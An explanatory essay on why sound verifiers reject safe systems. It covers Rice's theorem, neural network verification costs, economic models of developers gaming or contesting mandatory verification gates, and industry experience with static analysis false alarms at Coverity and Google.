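# Verifiers that reject safe systems: how developers respond, and what follows for mandatory AI verification

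## Why a sound verifier rejects some safe systems

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. The system may be a computer program, a chip or a neural network (a function with many numbers that engineers set by training it on examples). Unlike a test, which checks the system's output only for the inputs tried, a proof covers every input, so engineers use verification where a single bad input can do great harm.

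Automatic verifiers reject some safe systems. For programs in general, this is mathematically unavoidable. For most neural networks, it happens because exact verification takes too much computation. A developer whose safe system is rejected may change the system to suit the verifier, turn the verifier off, or complain to its makers. How much the verifier improves safety depends on which they choose. That choice matters even more under proposals to require AI systems to pass verification before use.

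### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a system and either approves it as meeting a stated property or does not. The *specification* is the exact statement of that property. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form for neural network specifications: whenever the input lies in one set, the output must lie in another. Robustness, the property researchers study most, fits this form. For an image classifier, the input set contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount, and the output set contains every result in which the correct label still gets the highest score.

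A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification. It is *complete* if it approves every system that meets the specification. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Verifier approves | Verifier does not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** (meets the specification) | Correct approval | False alarm; a complete verifier never gives one |
| **Unsafe** (violates the specification) | Missed violation; a sound verifier never has one | Correct rejection |

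A verifier can be sound by rejecting every system, or complete by approving every system. It is hard to build one that is sound and still approves a large share of the safe systems. Liu and colleagues also require termination, meaning that the verifier always finishes. They let a verifier answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no", but a complete verifier must never answer "unknown". A developer who needs approval is no better off with "unknown" than with "no".

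Authors use the usual names for the two errors, "false positive" and "false negative", in opposite senses. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) call a robust input that the verifier rejects a false negative, and they point out that a sound verifier has no false positives. People who write about bug-finding tools mostly call that same rejection a false positive. However, in *Soundness and Completeness Warnings in ESC/Java2*, Kiniry, Morkan and Denby (2006) used "false positives" for the errors that a checker for Java programs misses. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), uses "false negative" first for a reported violation that cannot happen in the real system, and two pages later for a real violation that the verifier failed to report.

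Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* traces a similar confusion over the word "sound". An analysis is sound when what it reports is true, but analyses report different things. A verifier's approval means that there are no errors, while a bug-finder's warning means that there is one. A sound verifier therefore never misses an error, and a sound bug-finder never gives a false warning. The term *false alarm* avoids this ambiguity because it means a warning about, or a rejection of, something that meets the specification. A false alarm that blocks use is a *false rejection*.

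### Rice's theorem

No verifier for general programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish. This follows from a theorem proved in 1951 by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text of the code, such as whether it contains a certain word, which are easy to answer.

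No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever divides by zero. To see why, suppose a perfect checker could. Take any program P that contains no division, and any input, and write a new program that runs P on that input and then computes 5/0. The new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches its last line. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any such P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same argument works for almost any other behaviour in place of 5/0.

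Any general verifier must err, give up or run forever on some programs. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe program, so it must fail on some safe ones. Cousot concludes in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that, for every automatic method, there are infinitely many programs that trigger a warning about an error that can never happen.

The theorem is about a single method that must handle every program. It doesn't establish how often a good verifier fails on the programs people actually write, and a person can still prove that a particular program is safe. Designers of a verifier can also require programmers to write in a restricted style, or to add notes that help with the proof, and approve only programs that comply. Type systems, the rules many programming languages use to keep text from turning up where a number belongs, work roughly like this. The compiler (the program that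 translates code into instructions the machine can run) checks whether the code follows these rules and doesn't need to predict everything the code will do. It therefore rejects some programs that would have run without a fault, because they break the rules.

### Neural networks: exact answers at a high price

Rice's theorem applies to programs that can loop indefinitely. An ordinary feed-forward network cannot loop, because numbers pass only once through its fixed stack of layers. If the network uses ReLUs, a common building block, exact verification is possible.

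A ReLU has two states: it passes a positive number on unchanged or replaces a negative one with zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and efficient methods can determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. A verifier could be both sound and complete by checking every combination of states, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations. The toy network that Meng and colleagues use as their running example has four ReLUs and 16 combinations. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

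Good search methods skip most of these, but no known shortcut always works. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in a 2017 proof and confirmed that the task is NP-complete. This means that, unless P equals NP, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They also showed that the problem is this hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. In practice, networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

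Loops make undecidability a problem again. Recurrent networks feed their earlier results back in as they read a sequence, and *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) lists a basic question about them as undecidable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the point to very small networks. A network only four units wide, run repeatedly on its own output, can carry out any computation that a computer can. So exact answers exist for a network that takes one input and gives one output, but may not exist for a system built around that network.

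Designers have to give up soundness, completeness or speed. Meng and colleagues found that early verifiers for neural networks were sound and complete but slow, which was tolerable while the networks were small. Most later ones give up completeness to stay sound and fast. That is a reasonable choice for a safety tool, but it means that they reject some safe systems.

### How over-approximation produces a false alarm

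Designers make verifiers fast by *over-approximation*. Cousot pictures every possible run of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. The program is safe if no curve enters the zone. Since nobody can compute all the curves, the verifier computes a simpler region that is certain to contain them all. If the whole region stays clear of the zone, so does every curve, and the approval is sound. If the region touches the zone, either some curve enters it or the program is safe and only the region's padding around the curves touches the zone.

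Interval arithmetic is the simplest version: in place of each number, the verifier keeps a lowest and a highest possible value. Take a program that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

1 / (x − x + 0.5)

The divisor is always 0.5, so the program never divides by zero. An interval verifier proceeds as follows.

1. It records x as the range from 0 to 1.
2. For x − x it applies the rule for subtracting ranges: the lowest result is the lowest first number minus the highest second number, and the highest result is the reverse. That gives 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so the range runs from −1 to 1.
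3. It adds 0.5 and gets the range from −0.5 to 1.5.
4. This range contains 0, so the verifier reports a possible division by zero.

Each step is correct interval arithmetic, but step 2 loses information because a range doesn't record that both numbers are the same x. A second program might take two independent numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, and compute 1 / (x − y + 0.5). This program is unsafe because its divisor can be zero, for instance when x is 0 and y is 0.5. The verifier derives the same range for both programs, so it has to treat them alike. To be sound, it must reject the unsafe program, so it must also reject the safe one.

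This happens with real code too. Linux has a built-in verifier that checks small programs before the kernel, the core of the operating system, will run them. In *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof*, Sun and Su present a program that takes a number r between 0 and 15, moves r bytes into a 16-byte stretch of memory, and then moves 15 − r bytes further. The two moves always add up to 15, which is the position of the last byte, so the program is safe. But the verifier adds two ranges of 0 to 15, gets 0 to 30, and rejects the program because a read might fall outside the stretch.

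The verifier can be more precise if it does more work, for example by cutting the range of x into pieces and checking each one separately. Two pieces are not enough in the example, since with x between 0 and 0.5 the divisor's computed range runs from 0 to 1 and still contains 0. With three equal pieces, the computed range shrinks to about 0.17 to 0.83 and the alarm disappears. This triples the work for one input, and cutting each of ten inputs into three gives 59,049 combinations to check. If the program had added 0.01 instead of 0.5, a single input would need more than a hundred pieces. A verifier could also keep x as a symbol and cancel x − x, which removes the false alarm in this example but makes the reasoning much harder in general. A programmer could also delete the x − x. Verifiers that push ranges through the layers of a neural network lose information in the same way.

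### Four sources of rejection

A safe system can fail to get approval because of loose approximation, resource limits, bugs in the verifier, or a specification stricter than safety requires. These causes look much the same to the developer.

Approximations can be cruder than the one in the interval example. The Java checker that Kiniry and colleagues studied had such a weak model of decimal arithmetic that it could not prove 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. With whole numbers, it could prove 2 + 2 = 4 but not 2000000 + 2000000 = 4000000. This was because its designers had it treat every number above a million as a symbol of unknown size, to prevent overflow in the prover's own arithmetic.

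A sound verifier can reject a safe system that it could have proved safe with more time or memory. Maleki and Adibi give an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They used a fast, loose verifier and a slow, tight one. The slow verifier alone certified 22 per cent of the inputs as robust and took 156 minutes. When they ran the fast verifier first and used the slow one only on the remaining inputs, they certified 36 per cent in 72 minutes. In principle the slow verifier should have matched the combined result by itself, but its computation often failed to converge. Both verifiers are sound, so the extra inputs certified by the combination were robust even though the slow verifier alone had failed to certify them.

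The same experiment shows how hard false alarms are to count. According to Maleki and Adibi, at most 48 per cent of the inputs could be robust. For another 12 per cent, then, nobody knows whether the rejection was right. A false alarm can be identified only when somebody finds a proof that the verifier missed, so the count of known false alarms is a minimum for the true number.

A bug can make a verifier reject a safe system even when neither the system nor the verification method is at fault. Kiniry and colleagues report that the theorem prover inside their checker occasionally crashed. Bugs can also make a verifier accept an unsafe system, in which case its implementation is unsound even if the method is sound.

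A verifier can also reject a safe system without making a mistake, if the specification asks for more than safety needs. For example, a rule might forbid any division by zero. In standard floating-point arithmetic, such a division gives "infinity" and the program continues, so a program that handles the infinity sensibly is safe but still breaks the rule. Meng and colleagues describe a similar problem for neural networks. If the specification requires a network to give the same answer even after changes so large that the image shows something else, a network that changes its answer is behaving reasonably but fails verification.

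Some of this mismatch is hard to avoid. Bollig notes that nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. People therefore specify properties they can define, such as stability under small changes, and hope that these are close to what they care about.

Strictly speaking, a false alarm is the rejection of a system that meets its specification, and only loose approximation, resource limits and bugs produce one. A better method, a bigger computer or a bug fix will clear it. If the specification itself is too strict, even a perfect verifier would reject the safe system, so somebody has to change the specification.

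Developers often cannot tell which case they face. Kiniry and colleagues wrote that information about where their tool's reasoning was weak was among the features users requested most, and they built an extension that warns when code runs into a known weakness. The warnings that developers call false positives can therefore include both cases, and even real faults. The blog post *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), on the experience of the software-checking company Coverity, reports that a developer who does not understand a warning will mark it as false even when the bug is real. Coverity avoided its more sophisticated analyses for that reason.

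### Advisory checks and gates

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the verifier's result controls. An *advisory check*, such as an editor tool that underlines suspicious lines, produces warnings that the developer may ignore. A *gate* is a check that a system must pass before anyone can run, sell or release it. The Linux kernel's verifier is a gate because the kernel does not run programs that fail the check.

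When an advisory check raises a false alarm, developers spend time reading and dismissing it, and they trust the next warning less. How much less depends on the share of alarms that are false, which depends in turn on how common real faults are. At a gate, a false alarm stops a safe product until somebody changes the product, the check or the rule. An advisory tool can also respond to an "unknown" result by showing no warning, as the Java checker did when its prover hit the time limit before finding anything suspicious. A sound gate cannot do that, because letting a system through means approving it.

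Much of the evidence on how developers treat alarms comes from advisory tools, most of which are neither sound nor complete. Vivek Haldar, comparing accounts of Coverity's tool and of FindBugs, a bug-finder in use at Google, noted that both miss real problems and report false ones. In their manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits, Sridharan, Smaragdakis and colleagues (2015) wrote that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not make unsound choices on purpose. For example, many such tools for JavaScript assume that a command does nothing when it runs freshly assembled text as code, because the sound assumption, that it might do anything, would swamp the results. Their claim does not cover type systems and other analyses that check a program piece by piece.

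Studies of bug-finders are therefore good evidence about false alarms in general, but weaker evidence about sound verifiers. If anything, they probably understate the problem, because the maker of a bug-finder can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed bugs, and the maker of a sound verifier can't. As an example of how soundness can limit an analysis, Smaragdakis described one for Java programs that reports a result only when the result is guaranteed to cover every possibility. It gave results for about 40 per cent of the variables in realistic programs and had to assume that the rest could hold any value.

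## When it pays to comply with a check, ignore it or evade it

How a developer responds to a false alarm depends largely on what each response costs. The model below illustrates this with made-up numbers and is not taken from the literature. It assumes that developers care only about their expected earnings. Most care about more than that, but the assumption makes it easier to see which behaviour the check itself encourages.

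### When most alarms are false

Let a be the share of safe systems that a verifier rejects, and p the share of all systems that are unsafe. A sound verifier rejects every unsafe system, so the share of its rejections that are false is

a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p]

Suppose the verifier rejects every unsafe system and 10 per cent of safe ones, and 2 per cent of all systems are unsafe. Out of 1,000 systems, it rejects all 20 unsafe ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. So 98 of its 118 rejections, or 83 per cent, are false.

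The 83 per cent and the 10 per cent are easy to confuse. A vendor can truthfully say that the tool clears nine safe systems out of ten, while a customer finds that about five warnings in six are wrong. The false share also grows as developers get better at their work, so a tool that is a great help with sloppy work can be a nuisance once the work is careful. The false share of rejections is 29 per cent when 20 per cent of systems are unsafe, and 95 per cent when only 0.5 per cent are.

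### Ignoring a warning

Suppose investigating a warning from an advisory check costs $500 of working time, and a real fault costs the developer $2,000 if nobody fixes it. Only 17 per cent of warnings are real, so investigating one saves about $340 on average. That is less than the $500 it costs, so the developer does better to ignore the warning.

Investigating warnings starts to pay when a quarter of them are real, since $500 is a quarter of $2,000. To reach that share, the verifier would have to reject about 6 per cent of safe systems instead of 10. If investigation cost $300 a warning, the developer should investigate every one even at the 10 per cent rate.

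If the same fault costs society $20,000, because most of the harm falls on other people, investigating a warning saves about $3,400. It would still be worthwhile if the verifier rejected almost 80 per cent of safe systems. A developer who calls the tool too noisy and a regulator who calls the developer careless can therefore both have calculated correctly. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would change the developer's decision even if the tool did not improve.

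Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made a similar argument about computer users who choose weak passwords and ignore security warnings. It is rational for them to reject security advice because the losses it prevents are small compared with the effort it demands. The neglected burden in Herley's case is the users' own effort, whereas in the example above it is the harm to other people, so ignoring the warning can be right for the developer and still bad for everyone else.

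### What a gate rewards

At a gate, the developer chooses between building a safe system and trying to get an unsafe one through. Let V be the value of approval to the developer, and c the extra cost of making the system safe. Let g be the chance that an unsafe system passes because the developer *games* the check, which means satisfying it without making the system safe. Even with a sound verifier, g can be above zero, because the specification may leave out a danger, the verifier's code may have a bug, or the developer may submit one system and sell another.

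If gaming itself costs nothing, a safe system earns V(1 − a) − c on average and an unsafe one earns Vg. The developer prefers to submit a safe system only if

V[(1 − a) − g] > c

The left-hand side is the reward for safety: the extra approval value that a developer can expect from being safe. With V = 10 and c = 4, three cases look like this:

| False rejections (a) | Successful gaming (g) | Safe system earns | Unsafe system earns | Reward for safety |
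|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Only a reward of 9 covers the cost of 4. Raising either g or a by 0.6 cuts the reward to 3, so successful gaming and false rejections weaken the incentive equally. They affect the public very differently, though. When developers can game the gate, an unsafe product reaches the market six times out of ten. When the gate rejects 70 per cent of safe systems and nobody can game it, no unsafe product gets through, but developers have no reason to make safe ones either.

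Tightening a check to stop gaming usually increases false rejections, so it strengthens the incentive to comply only if g falls by more than a rises. For example, moving (a, g) from (0.1, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.3) leaves the reward at 3, because a rises and g falls by the same 0.3.

In the model, developers have no other reason to be safe, but even a modest one can make safety pay better than gaming the check. If an unsafe product that reaches the market later costs its maker 2 in lawsuits, gaming in the second case earns 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 4.8, slightly less than the 5 that a safe system earns.

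### Withdrawing, contesting and redesigning

Developers can also *withdraw*, which earns nothing and costs nothing. A developer will therefore submit a safe system only if V(1 − a) is more than c, which in the example means a must be below 0.6. At 0.7, submitting loses 1 on average, so withdrawing is better. If the developer can sell the product somewhere without a gate, withdrawing is worth more than zero and becomes the better choice at lower rates of false rejection.

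A developer can *contest* a rejection. Suppose an appeal costs 1 and succeeds half the time for a safe system. The option to appeal a rejection is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. With a at 0.7, this raises the expected earnings of a safe system from −1 to 1.8, so submitting it pays again. But if the people who hear appeals are just as lenient towards unsafe systems, an unsafe system also earns 4, and allowing appeals has made things worse. If only one in ten appeals for unsafe systems succeeds, developers gain nothing by appealing for them. An *escape hatch*, a permitted way to use something the verifier cannot approve, likewise helps only if the people who review its use can tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

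Finally, the developer can *redesign* the system so that the verifier can approve it. If this costs 2 and lowers the false rejection rate from 0.7 to 0.1, a safe system earns 9 − 4 − 2 = 3, which is better than contesting or withdrawing. The cost of redesign includes any speed or usefulness the product loses. Because the system was already safe, the redesign makes it easier to verify but no safer.

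### The same sum in criminal law

Economists who study crime have long used the same condition, with a fine in place of the value of approval and the gain from a crime in place of the cost of safety. As Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Png showed in 1986 that if people care only about expected money, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, because wrongful acquittals make crime more attractive and wrongful convictions make obeying the law less attractive.

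Rizzolli and Stanca tested this with students, who could take €10 from another participant and risk a €10 fine. When every thief was fined and no one else was, 29 per cent of the 48 students in the first study stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81 per cent stole. When every thief was fined but so were half the honest students, 86.5 per cent stole. In a second study, in which each of 144 students made a single decision, wrongful fines had a clearly larger effect, with 92 per cent stealing, compared with 75 per cent when thieves could wrongly escape.

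Risk aversion can explain that difference. Someone wrongly fined loses money without having gained any, while someone who wrongly escapes a fine keeps a gain. When the experimenters changed the starting sums to even this out, the difference disappeared. The same reasoning applies to a gate, where the worst outcome is to pay for safety and still be rejected. A small firm that one rejection could ruin has more to fear from false rejections than the model implies. But the participants were students playing for small sums, so the percentages don't show how many companies would cheat.

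*The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* argues against the equal weighting because people who obey the law are less likely to end up in court. This objection is good for courts but weak for gates, since every developer who wants approval has to go through the check.

### Tests that people can game

So far g has been fixed, but in practice it depends on the test's design and on the resources needed to game it. Several groups have studied how to design tests that account for this.

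*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change what the Jury observes, at a cost. In its example, a school knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school selects on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, every such change counts as gaming, and Contestants make the change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth.

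The Jury can respond by raising its threshold. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family would pay up to the price of 40 books for a place. The school should then require 140. A family with 101 books will buy the 39 it needs, but a family with 90 would need 50 and won't buy them. When costs have this simple form, Hardt and colleagues give a fast method that gets as close as one likes to the best possible accuracy. They also proved that, for costs in general, even a good approximation is NP-hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no fast method can always find even a locally optimal rule, unless two classes of problems that theorists believe are different turn out to be the same.

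The raised bar sorts the families correctly, but the family with 101 books has bought 39 useless ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls this the *social burden*, the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. An institution has to trade off its own accuracy against this burden. A developer who redesigns a safe system to satisfy a verifier bears the same kind of cost.

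Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) also arrive at a raised bar in *Test Design under Falsification*, with car emissions as the main example. A manufacturer can secretly falsify a car's result, and larger falsifications cost more. The regulator wants to approve only cars that meet the true standard, and it can commit in advance to approving certain results with only some probability. If falsification is expensive, the best test sets the bar above the true standard, just high enough that makers of cars below the standard don't find it worthwhile to falsify a passing result. The regulator expects makers of cars that meet the standard but miss the bar to falsify their results, so all the compliant cars pass and all the others fail.

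When falsification is cheaper, even the highest possible bar no longer deters the makers of slightly dirty cars from cheating, so the best test approves some of those cars to remove the reason to cheat. If falsification is cheaper still, and the cars are on average bad enough that the regulator would reject them untested, the best test also has to reject some compliant cars. In the gate model, a and g are then both above zero even under the best test. When falsification is free, no test gives the regulator any information.

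Both models assume that the effort people put into passing is wasted. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) instead lets people choose between real improvement and gaming. Its main example is a student with limited hours and a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, an hour of preparing to cheat adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counts, the student gains more by preparing to cheat than by studying. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 3, so the student studies.

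More generally, the student's choice depends on how long it takes to match the points from an hour of study using tricks. Here it takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes. If each trick yielded 5 points an hour, it would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever any such scheme can produce the effort the teacher wants, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

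So two gameable checks can together do what neither does alone, provided that real safety work counts towards both and each trick works on only one. But the theorem assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how effort turns into scores, and that a higher score is always worth having. A gate has a pass mark, and a developer who expects to clear it has little reason to go further. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) draws the same distinction, and in its pass-or-fail model people invest only enough to pass with reasonably high probability.

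Audits are another way to make gaming less attractive. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or lie about assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so a liar who gets caught loses 2 compared with one who doesn't. If the lender detects 5 per cent of lies, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, and the applicant lies. If it detects 40 per cent, lying costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20 per cent, so any higher rate makes earning the credential the better choice.

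Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter gaming. More auditing than that does harm, because audits also accuse some honest people. The two also found that a lender who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers heavy penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers light penalties and a lot of detection. These results assume that applicants know the audit rates beforehand.

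### A safety floor that lowers safety

Even a check that makes no errors can backfire when two firms share the work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), one firm builds a general-purpose AI model and a second adapts it for a particular use. Either can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which in the simplest version depends only on how safe the final product is. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both. Enforcement is perfect, and neither firm can game it.

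In the paper's example, the final product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. Setting a floor of 0.49 for the second firm lowers safety to 0.49, even though the product was already above the floor. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without the floor. With it, the first firm can contribute nothing and leave the second to either do all the work or abandon the product. By the paper's formulas, the first firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the second's drops from 0.1875 to about 0.005, just enough to keep it from leaving.

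Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this simplest version, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some floor on the second firm alone backfires in this way. Floors on both firms can do much better. With a floor of 0.5 for the first firm and 1 for the second, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so until the law requires it.

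### What the models leave out

Models of AI regulation tend to leave out the errors that matter most in a mandatory check. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, finds that competition among the firms that build on an AI model generally leads to more investment in safety, but it assumes perfect enforcement and a workable audit. Adding false rejections to such models would be a useful next step.

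The gate model has the opposite weakness, because it treats rejection as random. Many verifiers give the same answer every time, and a developer who can run one privately knows the result before submitting anything. Private testing makes it easier to redesign a system, but also to game the verifier. If each of ten independent tricks has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent.

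The threshold for ignoring warnings also leaves out trust. It assumes a developer who judges each warning on its merits, however many false alarms came before. Shape of Code's *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010) describes two developers who give up instead. The first keeps a running balance, adding a point for every real warning and subtracting one for every false alarm, and stops reading when the balance goes negative. If 83 per cent of warnings are false, there is an 83 per cent chance that this developer quits after the first warning. The second gives up after a fixed number of false alarms in a row. If that number is three and the same share of warnings is false, the chance of quitting after the first three warnings is 57 per cent. After quitting, either developer would miss every real fault that the tool went on to find.

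Developers whose employers make them answer every warning can't stop using the tool, but they may stop investigating warnings carefully. Paul Anderson, whose email prompted the Shape of Code post, pointed out that people who have seen many false alarms are more likely to mistake a real fault for a false alarm. This makes investigating less worthwhile. If the developer in the earlier example recognises only half of the real faults, investigating a warning still costs $500 but saves about $170 instead of $340.

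## Optional checks: how programmers treat static analysis warnings

A static analyser is a program that looks for faults in source code without running it. Programmers can usually ignore its warnings, so their habits show how people treat an optional check. They fix some warnings, suppress others and ignore a great many. False alarms are only one reason warnings go unfixed.

### What happens to a warning

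Suppose an analyser checks that code releases every lock it takes. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and if one part never releases it, the other may wait forever. The analyser finds each place where the code takes a lock and traces the possible paths from there. If a path exits the function without releasing the lock, the analyser reports the file, the line and the broken rule.

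A developer then *triages* the warning, deciding whether it is real and what to do about it. It may be a false alarm, for instance because the program can never take that route. If the fault is real, the developer can fix it now or leave it for later. A developer who doesn't want to see the warning again can add a *suppression*, an instruction in the code or settings that stops the tool from reporting it.

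Most of Coverity's customers ran its analyser overnight. Developers marked each warning in a database as real or false, and the tool applied the same marks on later runs. Developers therefore didn't have to dismiss the same false alarm every morning, but a real fault wrongly marked as false also stayed marked that way.

Programmers may leave a bug unfixed even when everyone accepts the warning as real. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, companies tended to fix everything if the tool found fewer than about 1,000 bugs. If it found more, they recorded the existing bugs and fixed only new ones. Leaving old bugs alone can be sensible, because changing code that has worked for years can break it.

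### Coverity's customers

By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed Coverity's analyser, for more than a billion lines of code in total. In an account of the business first published in 2010, Bessey and other Coverity staff wrote that a false alarm rate above 30 per cent can easily lead people to ignore the tool and overlook the real bugs among the false ones. Because they trust it less, they also dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. Coverity aimed for less than 20 per cent in its established checks, and usually chose to raise fewer false alarms even if that meant finding fewer bugs. The first few warnings mattered most, because people tended to reject the whole tool if about three in a row were false.

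Some of the real bugs that programmers dismissed were simple. One programmer insisted that a loop always runs at least once, and another that the C standard lets a program write one position past the end of an array. Both were wrong, but Coverity's staff found that arguing with customers lost sales. They preferred to invite as many of the programmer's colleagues as possible to the meeting, hoping that one would recognise the bug.

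For many years Coverity also left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other. Its engineers could find these errors fairly easily, but they couldn't explain them to many users. As a result, the commercial product lagged in some ways behind the research system it came from.

Even improvements to the tool could be unwelcome. At one company, version 2.4 found about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600. The manager was furious because the team's progress seemed to have vanished and because the old version had missed so much. Some companies responded to this problem by never upgrading. Others refused to upgrade shortly before a release, most commonly when they had turned the advisory check into a gate that decided whether the release could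 go ahead. Those companies kept the weaker version when a stronger one would have been most useful.

Coverity responded by trying to keep the change in results below 5 per cent per release, which ruled out whole classes of analysis techniques. Bessey and colleagues warned that their company was a single data point. The 30 per cent figure comes from their experience with customers, not from a controlled comparison.

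### Google's three failures and its later rules

Google had similar trouble with FindBugs, which checks Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three attempts to make it part of developers' routine. In 2006 a small team began running it every night over all of Google's code and posting the results on a web page. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few developers visited the page.

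The team then picked out the important warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 of them and fixed 640 (about one in six of those reviewed). Many of the unfixed warnings pointed to real bugs that nobody thought were worth fixing.

For the third attempt, the team posted warnings as comments on proposed code changes that colleagues were already reviewing. Google dropped this system in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in it, and they saw different results for the same code because each could filter the warnings differently.

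Google's engineers concluded that they should measure how developers respond to a warning as well as whether it is correct. They call a warning an *effective false positive* if the developer takes no positive action on it. A correct warning therefore counts as one if the developer doesn't understand it and leaves the fault alone, but a mistaken warning doesn't if it prompts the developer to make the code clearer.

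The two measures differed widely for one of their checks, which warned programmers who gave a text-formatting function the wrong number of values. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because they had supplied the right number. The warning was correct every time, because the programmer had used a kind of placeholder that the function doesn't recognise. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to say which placeholder the function accepts, although the analysis was no more accurate than before.

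Google now applies different limits at different stages. The strictest apply to compiler checks, where a failure stops the program from being built. Google's C++ compiler team had found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so it made its new checks produce errors instead. Such a check must have no effective false positives and a message that is easy to understand and act on. Before enabling a check, the team runs it over all of Google's code and fixes every existing violation so that old code still builds.

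Checks that appear during code review may have up to 10 per cent effective false positives. The article's first author chose that number "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to satisfy developers and matches the limit at other companies. Reviewers can click "Not useful" or "Please fix" on each warning. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10 per cent, the team turns the analyser off until its makers improve it. In early 2018 reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. That is a good record, although it doesn't count reviewers who silently ignored a warning.

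Google accepted missed bugs in exchange for this popularity. Its widely used analysers are fairly simple and don't follow data through a whole program. More ambitious ones would need a large investment and would have to produce far fewer false alarms than research tools usually do. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* acknowledges that many serious problems can't meet the standard for compiler checks, and that developers in fields such as aerospace, where some use sound analysers, may make different trade-offs. Google can make a gate acceptable by leaving out every check that produces false alarms, but a regulator that needs to rule out a particular danger can't choose its checks that way.

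### What developers say they want

Interviews and surveys confirm that developers dislike false alarms, but they dislike other problems with the tools at least as much. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought the tools were worth using. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, including false alarms and the number of warnings. One developer described a long list of FindBugs warnings as "a bunch of junk to sift through". Seventeen had trouble adjusting the tools to their needs, and 19 said that the results didn't explain well enough what was wrong or what to do about it.

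The sample was small and included only people who had tried such a tool. Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed a wider group for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, inviting 2,000 randomly chosen developers at Microsoft. Of the 375 who replied, 90 per cent would accept a tool if 5 per cent of its warnings were false. Only 47 per cent would accept a false-warning rate of 15 per cent, and 24 per cent would accept 20 per cent. Most respondents would therefore have rejected a tool that only narrowly met Coverity's target.

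Yet false alarms came third among the complaints, after unwanted default checks and badly written warnings. When Christakis and Bird asked developers to choose, 49.3 per cent preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7 per cent preferred fewer missed bugs.

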